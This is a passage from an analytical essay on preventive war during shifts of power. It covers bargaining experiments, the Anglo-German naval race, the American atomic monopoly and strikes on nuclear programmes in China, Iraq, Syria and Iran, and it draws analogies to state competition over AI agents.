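The smaller shift reduced the value of an immediate war from 11 tokens to 9, so an offer of 10 should have been enough to prevent one. When declining players received that offer, they still fought 25 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent in the baseline.

Binding promises reduced the number of wars only if they were generous. When the rising player committed to at least 11 tokens over both stages, war followed in 32 per cent of games. When the promised total was lower, which happened in about two fifths of games, war followed in 60 per cent. Non-binding announcements had no measurable effect. Compared with the baseline, commitment raised the declining player's average earnings from 10.2 tokens to 11.8 but left the rising player's almost unchanged. A rising state might therefore be reluctant to build institutions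 that would make its promises credible, even though they would reduce the number of wars.

Chat lowered the rate of war more than any other treatment in which theory still predicted fighting. Players seem to have used it to agree on an equal division, either 10 tokens in the first stage and none in the second, or 5 in each. Declining players rejected a first offer of 5 31 per cent of the time after chatting, compared with 66 per cent in the baseline. But Abbink and colleagues could not tell statistically whether chat worked better than repeated play with the same partner.

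The two experiments lengthened the future in different ways, so the effect of repeated play need not contradict Tingley's result. Tingley's players had more periods in which to suffer from a single, permanent power shift. In Abbink and colleagues' treatment, the power balance reset before each game, so players could build a reputation and use it when the same problem returned. A single lasting rise in A's power would resemble Tingley's game more closely. If A and B instead went through a series of short-lived AI leads, what they learned in one round could help them keep the peace in the next.

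The cost of fighting made the largest difference. When war cost 9 tokens, it almost disappeared in later games, and declining players who received all 10 tokens in the first stage fought only 8 per cent of the time. When war cost 1 token, they fought 65 per cent of the time after the same offer. Attacks that risk little, such as sabotage that seems unlikely to bring retaliation, could therefore be more tempting than a conventional war. This is an inference, since the experiment modelled only decisive wars.

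### Why people fought less than predicted

Even when theory predicted certain war, many people chose peace. In Tingley's longer game, declining players accepted more than a third of first offers. Students in McBride and Skaperdas's longer games chose to split about a third of the time, and declining players in Abbink and colleagues' baseline kept the peace in 43 per cent of first stages. All three studies also found conflict where theory predicted none, so the students were not simply more peaceful than predicted.

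Dislike of risk probably explains some of the restraint. In Abbink and colleagues' baseline, the declining player got a sure 10 tokens by accepting the best offer. War gave an 80 per cent chance of gaining 15 and a 20 per cent chance of losing 5, an average gain of 11. An offer of 10 was also half of the total, which may have seemed fair. Fairness had less influence when war cost little, and declining players then often fought even after an offer of half.

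*War Is in the Error Term* argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and compares explaining a particular war to explaining why a coin came up heads. On that view, crossing the threshold in Fearon's formula raises the risk of war without making it certain, which is another reason not to expect a sharp divide. The laboratory results were close to this pattern.

AI agents might follow the formula more closely than students did. An agent told to maximize its state's average payoff might ignore fairness and risk, and it could practise the game thousands of times. It would then fight more often than people when the condition for war held, but less often when a peaceful offer was good enough. None of the three experiments tested AI agents, so this is a prediction.

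None of the experiments gave the two players different levels of patience. To do this, a new version of Tingley's game could give each player a separate chance of continuing, as Agranov and colleagues did in their coordination experiment. Fearon's condition would predict peace if the rising player had a 70 per cent chance and the declining player 30 per cent, and war if the two chances were swapped.

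## Germany between two shifts of power: the naval race with Britain and the war of 1914

In the laboratory games, each player was either rising or declining, but Germany before 1914 was doing both. It was rising at sea relative to Britain, which had by far the world's largest navy, and declining on land relative to Russia, which was rebuilding its army after losing a war to Japan in 1905. Germany planned its naval rise to take about twenty years, and Britain never attacked to stop it. The shift on land was expected to take only about three years, and many historians think it helped lead Germany to war.

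### A fleet planned over twenty years

Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz took charge of Germany's naval office in 1897. Bönker (2015), in *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912*, writes that the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 aimed at two German capital ships, the largest type of warship, for every three British ones. Tirpitz thought this smaller fleet would be enough because he expected Britain to avoid a battle that would leave it too weak against its other rivals, and therefore to accept Germany as an equal world power.

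His officials believed that Britain could not keep up. In the Imperial Naval Office's draft memo *The "Risk Fleet"* (1900), they calculated that the German battle fleet would grow from one third to two thirds of the strength of England's. They reckoned that by 1920 Britain would have to replace ageing ships amounting to nearly three times the German fleet authorized in 1898, and it already had trouble finding crews.

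The navy laws also gave German policy a longer time horizon than German politics had. They fixed the number of ships and the age at which the navy had to replace each one, so replacement would continue whichever parties controlled parliament. An AI agent would need similar protection to stay patient through changes of government.

Under Tirpitz's plan, Britain would not worry about the German fleet while it was small and would hesitate to attack it once it was finished. For some years in between, the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too weak to survive an attack. Tirpitz called these years the danger zone. According to Roads to the Great War's *The Tirpitz Danger Zone* (2021), a short blog post without references, he expected in 1909 that it would last about five more years. Before any war he wanted more battleships and submarines, larger harbours, forts on the island of Heligoland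 and, above all, a wider Kiel Canal, so that his largest ships could move between the Baltic and the North Sea. The widening was due to be finished in June 1914.

Fearon's model has no such middle period, because the rising state's strength jumps only once. When strength grows gradually, attacking the rising state becomes harder every year, so it has reason to avoid attention until its rival's best chance to attack has passed. Tirpitz accordingly hid how large a fleet he meant to build. In 1905 he considered 50 to 60 battleships, but believed that merely announcing this would lead Britain to strike first. He asked parliament for smaller additions in 1906, 1908 and 1912, which together would have given Germany 60 capital ships by 1920.

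### Fisher's threats

German leaders remembered that in 1807 the Royal Navy had bombarded Copenhagen and carried off the Danish fleet to keep it from Napoleon. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who became the professional head of the Royal Navy in October 1904, played on that memory. The journalist J. A. Spender recorded that Fisher told King Edward VII over dinner that British ships could go to Kiel and lead the German fleet away, as a policeman leads away a drunk. The king replied that Fisher must be mad. Spender's is the only account of the conversation, but in December Lord Selborne, the minister responsible for the navy, wrote to the prime minister about a similar proposal. Selborne was appalled and thought Fisher meant it.

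Dunley (2015), in *Sir John Fisher and the policy of strategic deterrence, 1904-1908*, argues that Fisher was bluffing. He finds no sign in the Admiralty's records of even a brief study of such an attack, and thinks Fisher wanted the story to reach Berlin so that German leaders would see how badly a war with Britain would go. Fisher was known for secrecy, yet he told the story to a journalist he had just met. Newspapers with links to him called for the destruction of the German fleet that autumn, though Dunley concedes that nothing ties Fisher directly to the campaign.

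The German government took the threat seriously. On Christmas Eve 1904 the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, told the British ambassador that many Germans expected an attack. The Kaiser overruled the chief of his army staff and reserved troops to seize Denmark if war came, to help keep the British out of the Baltic. In February 1905 a junior British navy minister, Arthur Lee, said in a speech that the Royal Navy would strike first, before the other side had read that war had begun. British newspapers hardly noticed, but the Kaiser summoned the ambassador in great agitation. The British prime minister, Arthur Balfour, thought the Germans absurdly sensitive.

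Dunley credits Fisher's policy with some success. During a crisis over Morocco early in 1906, some German leaders saw a good opportunity for war, but the Kaiser gave way, partly because he thought the navy was not ready. But fear of a British attack also led him to seek an alliance with Russia, and it did not slow the building of the German fleet.

### The Dreadnought and the scare of 1909

In December 1906 Britain completed HMS Dreadnought. It had ten heavy guns, while earlier battleships usually had four and a mixture of lighter ones, so it could hit much harder. Its steam turbines made it about three knots faster than most rivals, which let it choose the range at which to fight. All ships of the new type came to be called dreadnoughts, and admirals soon compared fleets mainly by how many each had.

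This change devalued Britain's own fleet most, because Britain had far more of the older ships than anyone else. Fisher argued that the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships, so the old lead would disappear anyway and Britain had better move first. When Germany began its first dreadnoughts in the summer of 1907, Britain had finished one and was building six more, counting battle cruisers, which were faster but had thinner armour. But a lead of seven ships was much easier to overtake than the dozens of older battleships it replaced. The change also created a problem for Germany, because the new ships were too large for the Kiel Canal. The canal work that Tirpitz was waiting for in 1909 was therefore a result of the Dreadnought.

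Germany's navy bill of 1906 provided for three large ships a year, and a second bill in 1908 raised the rate to four for the next four years. In March 1909 British ministers told Parliament that Germany might be building faster than it admitted and could have 17 dreadnoughts by the spring of 1912. Tirpitz had in fact promised some contracts to shipyards before the Reichstag voted the money; he said this was to keep prices down. The British government had planned to order four ships that year but ordered eight after a public campaign for that number. In the spring of 1912 Germany had nine dreadnoughts in service, compared with the 17 that ministers had said were possible.

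The forecast was nearly twice the true figure, and Britain secured its lead by building ships in response to it. Bönker counts 45 British dreadnoughts and battle cruisers in service or under construction at the outbreak of war, against 26 German ones. By this count, Germany had 58 per cent of British strength, but its plan required 67 per cent.

The historian Matthew Seligmann explains Tirpitz's error in a collection edited by Morgan-Owen (2017), *Jutland, History, and the First World War*. Tirpitz thought 60 German battleships would oblige Britain to have 90, more than it could pay for or crew. Britain built the ships and kept making them larger, faster and better armed, so Germany had to compete on cost as well as numbers. The British government raised new taxes to pay for this, while the German government found it harder and harder to raise money. Agreements with Japan, France and Russia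 also let Britain bring ships home from distant seas. Tirpitz planned twenty years ahead but badly underestimated how Britain would respond.

### Why Britain did not attack

Unlike the declining state in Fearon's model, Britain could stop its decline by building more ships, which was expensive but far cheaper than a war. A surprise attack would also have had a less lasting effect than victory has in the model, because sinking the German fleet would have left the shipyards standing. Germany might also have responded by attacking France. These reasons are inferences from Britain's situation, since the British government never seriously considered an attack and so left no record of why it decided against one.

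Britain also had other enemies. In late 1904, when an attack on the German fleet would have been easiest, Britain was close to war with Russia, whose warships had fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea. Bönker finds that fears of France and Russia did much to shape British naval policy until well after 1906. Some historians go further and argue that the Admiralty never worried much about the German fleet. Seligmann disagrees, pointing out that British naval intelligence was assessing the German danger from the start of the century. The dispute matters for the study of preventive war because, if the Admiralty was not very worried, Britain's restraint is poor evidence of how a state behaves when it sees its own decline coming.

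### The Russian programme

Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and planned to defeat France in about six weeks, before Russia could use its full strength. Russia was about to make that plan unworkable. Its Great Programme, which became law in July 1914, would add nearly half a million men to the peacetime army by 1917. France was also lending Russia money to build railways towards the German border, which would help it mobilise in under three weeks.

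Germany could not escape this decline the way Britain had escaped its own. In 1913 it added more than 100,000 men to its army, the largest peacetime increase in its history. But Russia had more than twice as many people, and some of the money Germany could have spent on its army had already gone to battleships.

Several pieces of evidence suggest that German leaders preferred an early war to a later one. On 8 December 1912, during a crisis in the Balkans, the Kaiser met his senior officers. The chief of the army staff, Helmuth von Moltke, said that war was unavoidable and that it should come "the sooner the better". Tirpitz asked for a delay of eighteen months. Moltke answered that the navy would not be ready even then, and that the army's position would keep getting worse. Each man's advice fitted his own service's prospects, since the navy was still in its danger zone and the army was weakening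 relative to its rivals.

According to the foreign minister, Gottlieb von Jagow, Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Russia would finish arming in two or three years and urged him to bring about a preventive war. Jagow says he refused. Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, chancellor in 1914, conceded in a private conversation in 1918 that the war had in a sense been preventive, because the generals had said Germany could still avoid defeat in 1914 but not two years later.

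None of this evidence is conclusive. Jagow wrote down his recollection after the war, when he had reason to blame the army. Bethmann Hollweg was not at the 1912 meeting, and an admiral who was there wrote in his diary that it had achieved almost nothing.

### What historians dispute

In the 1960s the German historian Fritz Fischer argued that Germany's leaders had wanted a war for world power and had decided at the 1912 meeting to start one when they were ready. His critics replied that the government then did little to prepare the economy for a long war and passed up better opportunities to start one. Others hold that Bethmann Hollweg took a calculated risk in July 1914. He backed Austria-Hungary against Serbia in the hope that Russia would stay out, and accepted a larger war if it did not, because he expected Germany's chances only to get worse. On this view, the Russian programme made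 a dangerous gamble seem acceptable but did not lead Germany to seek a general war. Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) spreads responsibility across several governments, including those of Russia and France.

We cannot tell from Fearon's model whether ambition or fear drove Germany, because either motive would have led it to prefer war in 1914 to war in 1917. If Russia had cancelled its programme, a government moved only by fear would have lost its reason to hurry, but an ambitious one might have waited for an even better moment. Russia never offered to cancel it, so historians have to infer motives from diaries and memoirs.

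The naval race probably contributed indirectly to the war. Bönker concludes that it did not cause the decision for war, since Britain had already won the race and diplomats had learned to work around it. But losing added to German elites' panic about their country's future as a world power, and he considers that panic a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914.

Russia's behaviour does not fit the model well. Under the model, a rising state should make large concessions to gain time, and Russia had only three years to wait. It had backed down in a similar crisis over Bosnia in 1909. In 1914 it supported Serbia and mobilised, partly because its ministers believed that another retreat would ruin its standing. The model leaves out this motive, which may lead a state to refuse concessions even when it expects to be stronger soon.

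### How far ahead leaders looked

In *Over the Horizon*, his book on leaders' time horizons, Edelstein (2017) describes the "now-or-later dilemmas" that both rising and established powers face. An established power can take on the burden of restraining a rising rival now or put it off, and the rising power can press its claims now or wait. In the 1920s Britain was too busy with its immediate economic troubles to deal with a possible long-term threat from Germany, and the two countries cooperated more than one might expect. According to the Modern War Institute, Edelstein finds that leaders who discount the future heavily tend to ignore slow shifts of power in favour of short-term gains. *Why Great Powers Procrastinate*, the Takshashila Institution's commentary on the book, adds that when one side's leaders look far ahead, the other side's often do not. A patient rising state may then hide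 its strength from an established power focused on the present.

Tirpitz needed that combination, and for about ten years he roughly had it. But the Kaiser, the chancellor and much of the public were less patient than he was. They wanted a great navy and international respect quickly, and German governments provoked crises over Morocco in 1905 and 1911 that increased British suspicion. The navy laws protected the shipbuilding programme from this impatience, but they could not protect diplomacy from it.

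They also made a failed policy hard to abandon. Successive chancellors and most civilian diplomats wanted an agreement to limit the race, and in February 1912 a British minister, Richard Haldane, went to Berlin to explore one. Bönker reports that Tirpitz could block any compromise, but thinks the talks would have failed anyway because neither government would accept a disadvantage. A state that gave a patient AI agent protected control over one part of its policy could have the same difficulty. Its ministers might undermine the long plan in other areas of policy, yet be unable to stop it once it had failed.

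Moltke's argument for war required much less patience than Tirpitz's fleet, because Moltke had to look only three years ahead. In Fearon's model, as in the gas field example, a fast shift is more dangerous than a slow one. Suppose Germany had a 55 per cent chance of winning a war in 1914 but would have only 35 per cent from 1917. If it discounted the future at 5 per cent a year, it would fight as long as the damage it suffered from war was less than about nine years' worth of everything in dispute. At 10 per cent, that limit would fall to about two years' worth. If the same shift came after twenty years, Germany would keep the peace at either rate even if war did it no damage, because Russia could compensate it by conceding everything in dispute for those twenty years.

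The naval race resembles the slow case, and the Russian programme resembles the fast one. The calculation uses the losses that leaders expect from war, and their expectations can be badly wrong. Moltke had warned the Kaiser years earlier that the next war would be long and exhausting, but the war killed about two million German soldiers and ended the monarchy. Leaders can also misjudge the shift in power. The political scientist William Wohlforth has argued that governments across Europe overrated Russia's strength before 1914. In the model, an exaggerated fear of decline leads to war as readily as an accurate one.

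### What carries over to AI

A new method could reset the AI race as the Dreadnought reset the naval race in 1906. It could make older systems nearly worthless, including those of the state that discovered it, and let a rival catch up without having built the earlier ones. Fisher's reason for building the Dreadnought would also apply, since a leader gains little by holding back if it expects others to make the same advance soon. But a battleship took two or three years to build, which gave Britain time to respond. If AI leads last only months, a state that falls behind will find it harder to recover by spending more.

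Tirpitz could not hide his ships for long, so he hid how many he eventually wanted, and Britain guessed too high. A government could similarly reveal its AI data centres but hide its plans for them. Other states could then mistake early orders with an innocent explanation for the start of a secret programme, as Britain did in 1909.

The main difference between the naval race and competition over AI agents is that rivals could count battleships. Britain's 1909 forecast for 1912 was badly wrong, but once the date arrived anyone could check it by counting the ships in service. The number of dreadnoughts was also a fair guide to a fleet's strength. AI agents are much harder to observe, and their number is a poor guide to a state's strength, so a mistaken estimate of a rival's AI could last much longer than Britain's error did. Tirpitz could also tie the end of his danger zone partly to the opening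 of a canal, whereas a state catching up in AI might have no visible milestone to show it, or its rival, that the most dangerous years were over.

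## The American atomic monopoly and later strikes on nuclear programmes

Between August 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs, and its leaders knew that the Soviet Union was trying to build them too. The United States was in roughly the same position as State A late in the transition period, ahead of a rival but expecting to lose its lead. According to the models, a state in this position may be tempted to fight while it is still ahead. The United States did not attack, though some prominent people urged it to. In later decades Israel and the United States did bomb the nuclear facilities of weaker states.

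### A small stockpile and a wrong forecast

The table gives declassified figures for the American stockpile, and estimates of the Soviet one that the analysts Robert Norris and Hans Kristensen made much later.

| Year | American bombs | Soviet bombs (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1946 | 9 | 0 |
| 1947 | 13 | 0 |
| 1948 | 50 | 0 |
| 1949 | 170 | 1 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1951 | 438 | 25 |
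| 1952 | 841 | 50 |
| 1953 | 1,169 | 120 |

The atomic monopoly at first gave the United States only limited power. In 1947 it had 13 bombs, all stored as parts. About forty trained people needed two days to assemble one, and in 1948 only about thirty aircraft could carry them. In May 1949 a committee of American officers reported that it expected the bombing of seventy Soviet cities to cause up to 2.7 million deaths and the loss of 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but not a surrender. It thought the Soviet army could still overrun Western Europe.

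American officials also misjudged how long the monopoly would last. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the wartime bomb project, spoke of up to twenty years, while many of its scientists expected three to five. In 1948 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) put the earliest possible Soviet bomb in mid-1950 and the most probable date in mid-1953. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. The CIA repeated its forecast on 20 September, while other officials were still analysing radioactive dust that an American aircraft had collected over the Pacific. The military-history site Weapons and Warfare attributes the Soviet speed to hard work, spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and American scientists' published description of the method.

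In Fearon's model, the declining state knows when its rival will become stronger. The American government expected its atomic monopoly to last several more years and learned only afterwards that it had ended. This mistake may have helped to keep the peace, because a government that expects to stay ahead for years can put off the decision to fight. Nobody in Washington knew that the summer of 1949 was the last chance to attack the Soviet Union before it had atomic bombs.

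### Who called for threats or war

In January 1946 Groves wrote that a "ruthlessly realistic" United States would destroy any unfriendly country's ability to make atomic weapons before it got far. Winston Churchill, then Britain's opposition leader, told the American ambassador in April 1948 that the West should order Soviet forces out of Berlin and eastern Germany and threaten to raze Soviet cities if they refused. The historian Marc Trachtenberg, in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89), finds such thinking surprisingly widespread from 1945 to 1954, especially in the air force.

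Later writers most often cite the philosopher Bertrand Russell and the mathematician John von Neumann, and tend to quote both loosely. Russell's position is well documented. From 1946 he argued that the West should use its superiority to press the Soviet Union into accepting international control of atomic energy. He expected the threat of war to be enough but was willing to see the threat carried out. In a private letter in May 1948, he wrote that war would be worthwhile even if Soviet armies first overran and ruined Western Europe.

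That November Russell spoke at Westminster School in London, and newspapers reported that he had called for immediate war. The printed text describes three possibilities: war before the Soviet Union had atomic bombs, war afterwards, or submission. Russell denied having urged an immediate attack. In 1953 he said that communists had invented the story that he had supported preventive war, but in a 1959 BBC interview he admitted that he had once held roughly that view and said he had forgotten it. The record therefore shows that he supported an ultimatum backed by the threat of war, but does not show that he supported an attack without one.

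The evidence on von Neumann, one of the founders of game theory, is thinner. The best-known remark attributed to him, that if people propose to bomb the Russians tomorrow, why not today, comes from a February 1957 obituary in *Life* magazine, and historians appear to have found no record of it from his lifetime. He did write in 1951 that the conflict with the Soviet Union would very probably lead to total war and that the United States should arm as fast as it could. In 1955 he told a Senate committee that he had been more militaristic than most. He is not known to have deduced his view from the prisoner's dilemma, which other mathematicians devised in 1950, although popular accounts sometimes say he did.

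Russell weighed the certain harm of a war now against a danger that would last for generations. A government that discounted the future steeply would give that danger little weight, so his argument would persuade only a patient one. This fits Fearon's condition, in which patience makes the declining side more willing to fight.

### The offer to give up the monopoly

The United States also offered to end its monopoly by agreement. In June 1946 its delegate Bernard Baruch proposed to the United Nations that an international authority should own or manage every dangerous nuclear activity, starting with uranium mines. States that broke the rules would be punished, and no permanent member of the Security Council could veto its own punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the system was working.

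Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. All states would first ban atomic weapons and destroy their stocks within three months, then discuss inspection. In December a United Nations commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan was never adopted.

Each side feared what the other could do before disarmament was complete. Baruch's timetable required the Soviet Union to open its territory and give up its own project while the United States still had bombs. Weapons and Warfare notes that Moscow believed the plan would obstruct the Soviet programme early and let the Americans avoid their side of the bargain later. The United States, under Gromyko's timetable, would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was secretly building some.

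Knowledge was also an obstacle to an agreement, as Chadefaux concedes it can be when states bargain over the sources of power. American scientists would still have known how to make bombs, so the Soviet Union would have been years behind if the agreement had collapsed. An authority that owned the mines might have slowed a return to bomb-making, but both governments would have had to trust it first.

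### What the monopoly achieved over Berlin and elsewhere

The American monopoly brought few visible concessions, although a state that expects to do better in a war should get better terms in peace. In September 1945 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, hoped that the bomb would make the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, more accommodating at a conference in London. Molotov joked about the bomb and conceded almost nothing. Over the next three years the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe. President Truman later claimed that he had made Stalin withdraw from northern Iran in 1946 by sending an ultimatum, but historians have found no such ultimatum.

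The Berlin blockade is the best case for the bomb's influence on Soviet behaviour. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the roads, railways and canals to the western half of the city, and the United States and Britain supplied it by air. In July Truman sent sixty B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, to Britain. Newspapers were free to assume that they carried atomic weapons, but none of these aircraft were able to carry them. Soviet forces harassed the transport planes but did not seriously try to shoot them down, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949.

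Many American officials concluded that their mixture of restraint and atomic threat had worked during the Berlin blockade. It may have discouraged Stalin from attacking the airlift, but he had other reasons to avoid a war with a much richer country, and the airlift fed the city. The bomb was more likely to help the United States hold a position than to make the Soviet Union give one up. Stalin already had an army in Poland, and he could doubt that Truman would destroy Soviet cities over who governed the country.

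A monopoly on a weapon is therefore a poor guide to bargaining power when the weapon suits only the largest disputes. Patient AI agents differ from such a weapon because their advantage in Rubinstein's model requires no threat of force.

### The reasons against preventive war

The Soviet test led Truman to order a review of American strategy. A team under Paul Nitze of the State Department wrote it between February and April 1950, and it became known as NSC 68, after its National Security Council number. *NSC-68*, a chapter in a biography of Nitze, explains that he had unusual freedom because there was not yet an influential national security adviser to take on such work.

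Nitze's team considered a deliberate war against the Soviet Union and rejected it, first on military grounds. The team judged that an atomic attack would do great damage but would probably not make the Soviet government give in, and Soviet forces could then occupy most of Europe and Asia. The United States would face a long war, and its allies would suffer most.

The other reasons were moral and political. Many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant and would doubt that their government had exhausted peaceful means. Europeans would share those doubts, so even a victorious United States would struggle to build a stable order. Defeating the Soviet army would also do little to settle the ideological conflict.

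The team rejected preventive war but allowed pre-emption. It wanted American forces ready to strike as soon as the Soviet Union attacked or, if possible, before a Soviet blow already on its way had landed. It recommended a large build-up of conventional and nuclear forces because it expected the Soviet Union to have about 200 bombs by 1954, enough to seriously damage the United States.

Most of these reasons concern the harm a war would do, which for the United States in 1950 included the probable Soviet occupation of Western Europe. The moral objections are harder to fit into the models, because some officials plainly thought a surprise attack wrong whatever it would achieve. An economist could still count those objections as lowering the payoff from an attack.

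### The temptation after 1949

Trachtenberg's article is mainly about the years after the monopoly. In his account, the American lead in usable weapons mattered more than the date of the first Soviet test. In late 1950, with rearmament hardly begun, American leaders were cautious in Korea because they thought themselves too weak to risk a general war. By 1953 they had many more weapons and were more willing to escalate. They also expected this advantage, the "wasting asset" of his title, to shrink as the Soviet arsenal grew.

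The most serious high-level US discussion of preventive war came about four years after the first Soviet atomic test. In September 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that a permanent race in nuclear weapons might become unbearably expensive. The United States would then, he wrote, have to consider whether its "duty to future generations" required it to begin a war at the best moment. A military study group raised a similar idea in 1954. Eisenhower decided against preventive war, and by the end of that year official policy ruled out both starting such a war and trying to provoke one.

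Eisenhower's question combines two motives from the models: the fear of decline and the cost of continuing an arms race that a war might end. He was also thinking well beyond the next election. According to the introduction to the biography *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze believed that two- and four-year election cycles made it harder to preserve American superiority. A patient agent could use long-term planning to sustain a build-up, as Nitze wanted, or consider what a long view might imply about war, as Eisenhower briefly did.

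### Crossing to mutual deterrence

Intriligator and Brito (1984), in *Can Arms Races Lead to the Outbreak of War?*, formally explain why these years were dangerous. They model a missile war between two nuclear states and ask whether each could attack without suffering intolerable retaliation. They find that building more weapons can lead to peace and disarming can lead to war, depending on how many weapons each side starts and ends with.

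An example shows why. Suppose the state that strikes first fires all its missiles at its rival's missiles, each destroying half a missile on average. The rival then fires what is left at the attacker's cities. If the attacker expects at least 100 missiles in return, it is deterred. If it expects fewer than 20, it can attack without much fear. Between those figures, its choice is uncertain.

| A's missiles | B's missiles | B has left if A strikes first | A has left if B strikes first | Situation |
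|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 10 | 10 | either can attack |
| 200 | 50 | 0 | 175 | A can attack, B cannot |
| 200 | 150 | 50 | 125 | A deters B, but B does not fully deter A |
| 300 | 300 | 150 | 150 | each deters the other |

When both states have only 20 missiles, each can attack safely and knows the other can too, so each has a reason to go first. When A has 200 and B has 50, peace depends on A's restraint. Mutual deterrence begins at 200 missiles each. If two states with 300 missiles each disarmed together to 20, they would return to the most dangerous case, shown in the first row.

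According to Intriligator and Brito, as described in Kugler and Zagare's *The Long-Term Stability of Deterrence* (1990), the United States and the Soviet Union passed through a period in which neither could deter the other and another in which only the stronger could, before reaching mutual deterrence around 1974. A missile defence can undo mutual deterrence. If A in the last row could stop nine tenths of B's surviving missiles, only 15 would get through, and A would again be able to attack.

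The obvious difficulty for the model is that no nuclear war happened during the transition. One explanation is that the United States was content with the existing order and did not want to attack even when it safely could. Kugler and Zagare reply that this cannot explain why the Soviet Union did not attack China, which was building a small arsenal during a bitter quarrel with Moscow, and they write that luck is the best explanation left within the model.

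Under Kugler and Zagare's theory, the early years of American superiority were fairly safe, while Intriligator and Brito count them as dangerous. Kugler and Zagare draw on research on conventional wars, which found that a dominant state seldom attacks because it already benefits from the existing order. The risk rises when a dissatisfied challenger draws level or overtakes it, though only about half of such transitions between major powers led to a major war. The peaceful record fits Kugler and Zagare better, but the Cold War is only one case, and their theory also places danger near parity, where the two superpowers later stayed at peace.

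Other critics question the model itself. Mayer (1986), in *Arms Races and War Initiation*, shows that the model's results are very sensitive to its assumptions, and that in alternative models mutual disarmament to moderate levels does not raise the risk of war. He accepts that almost complete disarmament is hazardous if security depends on being able to retaliate. Wolfson (1987), in *A theorem on the existence of zones of initiation and deterrence*, constructs a two-state case with no zone of deterrence. He also finds that the conditions sufficient for deterrence become less plausible as more states join the race, whereas Intriligator and Brito had argued that the spread of nuclear weapons could, under some conditions, make nuclear war less likely.

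*Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (1974), an earlier paper by Brito and Intriligator, includes patience in its model. Each government divides its income between consumption and weapons, and discounts the future. It buys missiles until the value of the yearly security from one more equals the price multiplied by the sum of its discount rate and its upkeep rate. If upkeep costs 5 per cent of the price a year, a government that discounts at 10 per cent buys a missile only if the security it brings is worth at least 15 per cent of the price every year. For a more patient government, with a discount rate of 1 per cent, the threshold is 6 per cent.

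A more patient State A would therefore buy weapons that B would think too expensive, even if both were equally rich and faced the same threat. This suggests that unequal patience could move the two states towards the second row of the table, where only A can attack.

Brito and Intriligator explain that an arms race settles down if each state reacts only to its rival's present arsenal, but may not if each uses current trends to predict the rival's future arsenal and buys weapons to meet it. Agents that are good at long-term planning would act on such predictions. Better forecasts could also warn both sides of an expensive race and lead them to negotiate, a possibility the model leaves out.

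### China, 1961 to 1964

The United States next faced the question over China. In September 1961 a State Department official, George McGhee, suggested encouraging India to test a bomb before China did, to reduce the political shock of a Chinese test. Secretary of State Dean Rusk rejected the idea. By 1963 President Kennedy was worried enough to consider using force. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson have reconstructed the planning from declassified files.

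In April 1963 the heads of the American armed services listed ways to pressure China, from diplomacy and blockade to sabotage by forces from Taiwan and conventional or nuclear air attack. In July the American envoy Averell Harriman went to Moscow to negotiate a test ban. He also had instructions to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join or at least tolerate action against the Chinese nuclear programme, but Khrushchev showed no interest.

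In 1963 and 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, made the main arguments against a strike on China's nuclear programme. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to change the military balance very little, since the United States would remain far stronger and China would have strong reasons to be careful. He also argued that American intelligence might not have found all the important plants, and that even a successful attack would delay the programme by only a few years and make the United States look like the aggressor.

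On 15 September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that it would be better to let China test a bomb than to attack without provocation. They kept the option of striking China's nuclear plants if war broke out with China for some other reason, and the president approved sounding out the Soviet government further. China exploded its first bomb on 16 October.

Satellite photographs taken in the summer of 1964 showed a tower at China's test site, but American intelligence analysts doubted that China would have enough material for a bomb before the end of the year. They were looking mainly for plutonium, and the bomb used enriched uranium. An attack on the suspected plutonium plants might therefore have left the source of the bomb's uranium untouched.

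### Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. Israel said that Iraq would use it to make plutonium for bombs. The reactor was not operating and inspectors had access to the site, but the reactor's purpose remained in dispute. Iraq was at war with Iran and did not retaliate directly.

The raid destroyed the reactor but probably strengthened Iraq's desire for a bomb. Drawing on Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer concluded in 2011 that Iraq had been drifting towards a weapons option before the raid and began a determined secret programme after it. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors found a large uranium enrichment effort that foreign governments had mostly missed. Supporters of the raid answer that enrichment took many years and that Iraq still had no bomb in 1991. Both claims can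 be true, because a strike can delay a rival's programme and also make its later work harder to detect.

Syria hid its reactor from the start, in a plain building in the eastern desert. In 2007 Israel obtained photographs from inside the building, which showed a nearly complete reactor of North Korean design. American intelligence agencies agreed that it was a reactor but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, partly because they knew of no plant for extracting plutonium. President George W. Bush declined to attack. Israel bombed the building on 6 September 2007 and said nothing in public, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate. Syria cleared the site, and no replacement reactor has been found.

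### Iran in 2025 and 2026

The strikes on Iran were much larger, and their effect remains uncertain. Israel attacked in June 2025, and the United States joined the twelve-day campaign. They destroyed or badly damaged every Iranian enrichment plant except one at Isfahan, which Iran had declared but has never opened to inspectors from the United Nations' International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Israel and the United States attacked nuclear facilities again in the war that began on 28 February 2026.

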